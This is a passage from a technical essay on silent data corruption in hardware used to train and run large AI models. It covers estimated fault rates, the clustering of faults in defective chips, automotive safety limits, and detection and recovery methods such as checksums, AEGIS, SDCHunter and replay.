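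Suppose 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, each has an average of 2,000 faults per billion hours, and a quarter of the faults are not masked. The expected number of failures is then 0.5.

In a data centre, engineers seldom know the fault rate and the masking separately. They count the incidents they notice, which gives them the product of the two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives the exact size of the cluster as 16,384 GPUs. The rate is therefore

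$$\frac{6}{16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per GPU-hour}$$

or about 280 per billion GPU-hours.

With only six incidents, chance matters a lot, and the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 600. A bigger problem is that the count leaves out every error that nobody noticed, so it is a lower bound on the true rate. In ByteDance's monitoring, only three of 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If Meta's engineers also noticed one in six, the true rate was about 1,700. (The bound assumes that all six were real. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts silent corruption among the suspected hardware causes, not the confirmed ones.)

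Other estimates are similar. The 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found in 35 million GPU-hours come to about 510 per billion. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from silent corruption or numerical problems such as NaNs in a newer Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Based on the paper's overall rate of 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day, and assuming eight GPUs per server, the 37 interruptions come to about 650 per billion GPU-hours.

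The table applies the Llama 3 rate to three cases.

| Case | GPU-hours | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One answer that takes one GPU 10 seconds | 0.003 | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| One GPU running for a year | 8,760 | 1 in 400 |
| 16,384 GPUs training for 90 days | 35 million | 10 |

The figure for a single answer is rough, because masking works differently in training and a large model needs several GPUs for each answer. But even if the rate were 1,000 times higher, the risk would be less than one in a million. Someone predicting a single answer can therefore ignore defective chips, and rounding is a bigger concern.

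A company that gives a billion such answers a day should still expect about one of them to go wrong. A forecast of the 90-day training run that assumes perfect hardware will probably be wrong.

### Why an average rate can mislead

The estimate treats all chips as equally likely to fail, which is reasonable for cosmic rays but not for manufacturing defects. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent corruption, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of computing platform. When the researchers added checks to training workloads on AI accelerators already known to be defective, the median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

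If one chip in 1,000 has that rate and the others never fail, the average over all chips is 916 per billion hours. This average implies that any given chip has a 0.8% chance of producing a wrong output in a year. No chip in this example behaves that way, because the defective one produces about eight wrong outputs a year and the rest produce none.

Faults were similarly concentrated in Meta's newer job, where Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. If the faults had occurred at random across the job's roughly 4,000 servers, nearly every interruption would have involved a different server.

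This clustering changes the chance that a run has no incidents, even when the average number stays the same. If ten incidents are expected and each occurs independently, that chance is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. If the incidents instead come from an average of two bad servers that cause five each, the chance of having none is the chance that the run includes no bad server, which is about $e^{-2}$, or 14%.

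It also means that one confirmed error is strong evidence about a particular chip. Before the error, an engineer might reasonably use the average of 916 per billion hours. After she traces the error to a defect in that chip, 916,000 is a better estimate.

Finding defective chips is slow. On one type of Google server, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, and checks in users' own software found 10%. Engineers found the largest share, 49%, by studying crashes and other suspicious events. For ordinary processors, one sign of a defect is that a machine keeps crashing on the same core but at different places in the code. A software bug would be more likely to cause crashes at the same place on many cores. More than 70% of the cores that Google's engineers suspected for this reason turned out to cause silent corruption.

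Even then, the cause can remain unclear. Google sends some of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis. Mitra and colleagues report that the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those chips.

### Limits for cars

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sets limits on random hardware failures. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the strictest level, ASIL D, allows 10 failures per billion hours, and ASIL B and ASIL C allow 100. Airbags and antilock brakes fall under ASIL D.

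The Llama 3 rate is 28 times the ASIL D limit, but it measures how often training was interrupted, and many of the errors that cause such interruptions would do no harm in a car. The ASIL D limit applies to failures that violate a safety goal, such as brakes that don't respond.

Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, worked out what the limit means for a real AI accelerator. The Ethos-U55 would be one part of a larger chip, so they gave it a share of the 10 permitted failures in proportion to its area. The smallest version would take up 12% of the chip and so gets 1.2 failures per billion hours. (They print 0.12, but the rest of their calculation fits 1.2.) A network that takes 0.3 milliseconds to process an input may then fail at most once in $10^{16}$ inputs:

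$$\frac{1.2}{10^{9}} \times \frac{0.0003}{3600} = 10^{-16}$$

One study simulated an accelerator's circuits and injected more than two million bit flips for each of three networks. All four versions of the accelerator met the limit for the automotive safety levels ASIL B and C, but none met the stricter limit for ASIL D.

Duplicating the whole accelerator would have fixed this but required 100% more area. The block that directs the flow of data and the block that decodes the weights were especially sensitive for their size. Duplicating only those two, and using sturdier storage circuits in two others, met the limit with 38% more area. The sensitivity of each block also depended on which network was running, so engineers need to know something about the network before they can tell which circuits most need protection.

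The numerical limits don't cover every kind of failure. *SISSA* (2024) explains that ISO 26262 separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which are hard to express as probabilities. A compiler bug is systematic, since it produces the same wrong instructions for every car. An accelerator can therefore meet the ASIL D limit and still run a faulty program.

### Running a computation twice or three times

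The simplest check is to run a computation twice and compare the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three runs, the software can take a majority vote. If each run has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error, the chance that two or more of the three go wrong is about 3 in a trillion.

Runs on the same defective chip aren't independent, though. The adder with the broken carry wire returns 0 for 3 + 1 every time, so three runs on it would all give the same wrong answer. A majority vote across three different chips would almost certainly give the right one. Mitra and colleagues argue that repeating a computation on the same chip still works better than one might expect, because the chip's internal state is rarely the same twice. This fits ByteDance's experience, where all 18 detected incidents involved intermittent faults.

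Duplicate and triple execution both miss software bugs, since every copy runs the same wrong instructions.

They also add a lot of overhead. Duplicating a circuit and adding a comparison more than doubles its area and energy use. Software can sometimes add less. *FastFlip* (2024) describes a compiler technique that duplicates instructions but adds only 41% to the running time on average, because it reorders them efficiently. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes a system that reduces the work needed to recover from an error. It runs every program twice, even when no error occurs, and records which tasks depend on which. If the final results differ, it repeats only the tasks that the error could have affected.

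Checking only some of the time also saves money. A defective chip keeps making errors, so occasional checks should eventually catch it, though some wrong results will go undetected first. Google's median defective accelerator produced one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking, so software that checked 1% of its running time would take about 12 years on average to see the first one. Checks that sparse are useful mainly for catching the chips that make errors most often.

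### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication has a mathematical property that allows a much cheaper check. Take this product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. There is a second way to get these sums without using the result. Add up each row of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply the first matrix by those two numbers:

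$$1\times 11+2\times 15=41, \qquad 3\times 11+4\times 15=93$$

In general, if $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1}=A(B\mathbf{1})$$

Suppose a defective circuit returns 58 instead of 50. The second row now adds up to 101 instead of 93, so it contains an error of 8. The same method applied to columns gives expected sums of 62 and 72, but the second column adds up to 80. The error must be in the entry where the second row and second column meet, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

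The check saves no work on a 2 × 2 matrix. But multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the row check adds only 17 million.

Some errors pass the check. If one number in a row is 8 too high and another is 8 too low, the row sum is still right. If a number in the second matrix was wrong before the multiplication began, both calculations use it and agree. The check covers only matrix multiplication, and Altenbernd and colleagues note that nonlinear steps often have no comparable property. They add that Ma and colleagues had little success with checksums on their defective machines, perhaps because the faults were outside the matrix circuits.

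Rounding can also make the two sums differ on a healthy chip. If the exact results in one row are 257 and 261, bfloat16 stores them as 256 and 260. The stored values add up to 516, while the second calculation, done with more precision, gives 518. The software must therefore raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds some threshold.

A good threshold is hard to choose for long rows. If a row has 4,096 entries between 256 and 512, rounding them all typically shifts the total by about 37. A threshold of 150 would rarely cause a false alarm, but an error of 50 in a single entry would usually go unnoticed. A threshold of 40 would catch more errors, but would raise a false alarm on more than a quarter of healthy rows.

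Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, avoids much of this rounding by adding up the rows of the chip's float32 running totals before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. When they injected errors about as large as the usual float32 rounding difference, these checksums detected 98% of them, while checksums of the rounded results detected none. The latter became fully reliable only for errors 10,000 times larger.

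### Checking during normal training

When AEGIS finds a checksum mismatch, it saves the numbers needed to repeat the suspicious part of the calculation, and repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It confirms an error only if the repeated result differs from the original. It also raises its threshold after a suspicious result and lowers it again after a period without any.

Attention has its own checksum. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so two sets of gradients in the backward pass must have the same column sums. Errors in many of the earlier steps of attention would make these sums differ.

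AEGIS also checks computations that the training software already repeats. To save memory, the software often discards activations after the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. The two versions should match bit for bit, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This comparison needs no threshold and covers operations that checksums can't, such as normalisation. It found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings found the other six, although AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of operations to save time.

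With this sampling, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. In tests with every check switched on, the slowdown was at most 2.6%.

AEGIS can miss errors in operations that it doesn't check or that its sampling skips, errors below the checksum threshold, and any fault that makes the same GPU return the same wrong bits twice. Lei and colleagues later found one more defective GPU when a fault in an unchecked operation, outside the main layers, disrupted a job. They also periodically repeated whole training jobs to look for missed errors and found none, but they don't rule out that some remain.

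### Replaying the run that went wrong

Zheng and colleagues used deterministic replay to measure how often each defect caused errors, and they built a system called SDCHunter around the same method. The system starts when something looks wrong, such as a sudden rise in the loss or an unexplained crash.

Before a replay of training can be used to detect hardware faults, the software has to remove every other source of variation by fixing the random seeds, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their numbers. ByteDance keeps these settings on during normal training so that a replay runs the same operations as the original. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

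A large training job keeps several copies of the model, each spread over its own group of GPUs. SDCHunter uses these groups in two phases:

1. It divides the groups into two halves, starts both from the same checkpoint and gives them the same data. As each group passes numbers from one set of layers to the next, the software records a fingerprint of them. A mismatch between the halves narrows the search to particular groups. If it isn't clear which side is wrong, a third copy on spare machines settles it. Engineers remove the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour.
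2. Away from the main job, the software replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one. This time it records a fingerprint of every intermediate result. The first one that differs identifies the kernel and the GPU responsible, usually in less than an hour.

There are two phases because detailed checks are slow. The table shows how much each level of detail slows a replay and what share of errors it covers.

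| Where the software checks | Extra running time | Coverage | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, partly, the kernel |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the kernel and the array of numbers |

The lightest checks would add three minutes to a one-hour replay, checks after each layer would add 22 minutes, and checks after each kernel would add nearly seven hours. SDCHunter therefore runs light checks on the whole cluster and detailed ones only on the few machines still under suspicion.

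SDCHunter had diagnosed 40 incidents by the time Zheng and colleagues described it. They report that it found every confirmed defective GPU in their comparison, but the comparison couldn't include defective GPUs that nobody had suspected. In a test with injected errors, which gives a better idea of its limits, SDCHunter caught 91% of the errors, while monitoring the loss caught only 16%.

SDCHunter's main weakness is that it replays steps only after a warning, so a defect that changes the weights while the loss stays normal would never trigger a replay. The first phase also replays fewer than 100 steps, so a fault that shows up in one replay out of 100 million will almost certainly not recur. To catch such a fault, engineers have to keep the workload that triggered the warning and repeat it many times offline. If every copy is wrong in the same way, comparing them reveals no fault, and engineers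 have to use machines they already trust.

Meta uses a simpler form of replay. Salpekar and colleagues run the same short training job on individual servers and look for any whose final checkpoint differs from the rest. To make the job deterministic, they turn off the optimised attention routines. The test could therefore miss some defects, since three of the eight faulty machines that ByteDance studied in detail failed in that kind of routine.

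Engineers can sometimes trace a hardware fault from the damage it causes. In one Meta model with 2 trillion weights, 32 neighbouring weights in a single expert suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers looked up which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

### Recomputing a suspicious step

Altenbernd and colleagues propose detecting faults by measuring how much the optimiser changes the weights at each step. If the size of the change suddenly jumps, the software computes the step again. This method needs neither a second copy nor a checksum.

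Let $\Delta R$ be the change in update size since the previous step, $\mu$ the average such change early in training, and $\Delta G$ the rise in the gradient's norm. With the setting they chose, the software recomputes the step if

$$\Delta R > \frac{\mu}{0.05\sqrt{\Delta G}}$$

If the norm rises by 1, the software repeats the step only if the update size changes by more than 20 times the average. If the norm rises by 100, a change of twice the average is enough. The software also repeats any step in which the norm is infinite or NaN.

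They tested the method by repeating their 10,000-step fault-injection experiment with recomputation switched on. In the smallest of the three models, faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. The results were similar for the other two models. The method slowed training by about 1%.

The test favoured the method in some ways. It used faults known to do a lot of damage, which are the easiest to notice. It also ran on a single GPU, and the researchers switched the fault off during each recomputation. On a real defective chip, the recomputation could go wrong too. Under the formula, an error that doesn't raise the gradient's norm cannot trigger a recomputation, however much it changes the update. The method would therefore probably miss many of the small errors that leave the loss normal but lead to different weights.

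AEGIS would have a better chance of catching those because it compares the actual results of many operations, but it requires changes to the training software for each kind of operation. The method of Altenbernd and colleagues uses numbers that the optimiser already has, and it can respond to a harmful error from any source.

### Getting back to a good state

Once an error has reached the weights, engineers usually reload a checkpoint from before the error and train again from there, because finding the defective GPU doesn't repair the model. If the error was silent, they may not know which checkpoints predate it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly disturbs the loss only 0.01% of the time, it can corrupt ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices. Finding the GPU by replaying the job in software alone could then take almost as much computation as three complete training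 runs.

Restarting also takes a lot of time when engineers know what failed. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If every failure stops all the GPUs for 10 minutes, only 44% of the time goes to training. In their system, when one copy of the model fails, the others continue training while it restarts. This cuts the interruption to about three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%. The system doesn't detect silent errors, so a copy that computes wrong gradients without crashing stays in the job.

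While one copy is missing, each step uses fewer training examples, so even a failure that engineers notice and handle correctly changes the final weights. In tests on 256 GPUs, this had an insignificant effect on the finished model's quality. But reproducing the exact weights would require a record of which copies were missing at each step, as well as the program and the data.

Recomputing the last step takes less computation and, if it works, produces the same weights that healthy hardware would have produced.

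### Why these mechanisms belong in the explanation

Suppose someone predicts a model's outputs from its specified program and is right a billion times. The program accounts for each output but only partly for the success of the predictions, which also depends on memory that repairs flipped bits, engineers who remove defective chips, and software that repeats suspicious calculations. Without these protections, more predictions would fail even if the weights and code stayed the same. A causally complete account of the functional sketch's reliability therefore has to include the protections.

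Error correction helps explain only some of a model's answers. If no bit flipped while the model was computing "Paris", error correction made no difference to that answer. But if a bit flipped and would have changed the answer to "Lyon" without correction, the repair is part of the reason the model printed "Paris", even though nothing in the output shows it.

Checksums and replays are programs too, so a sufficiently detailed functional sketch includes them and what the software should do when two results disagree. Whether the results ever disagree depends on the chips, which the sketch does not describe.

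A prediction can account for the protections without describing every transistor. If a training run would otherwise have ten harmful incidents and the checks catch 90% of them, about one will remain. For most predictions, that number is all the hardware detail a person needs, but it is valid only for the system where engineers measured it. The same weights would need a new estimate on chips without error-correcting memory, or in a cluster where nobody replaces defective GPUs.
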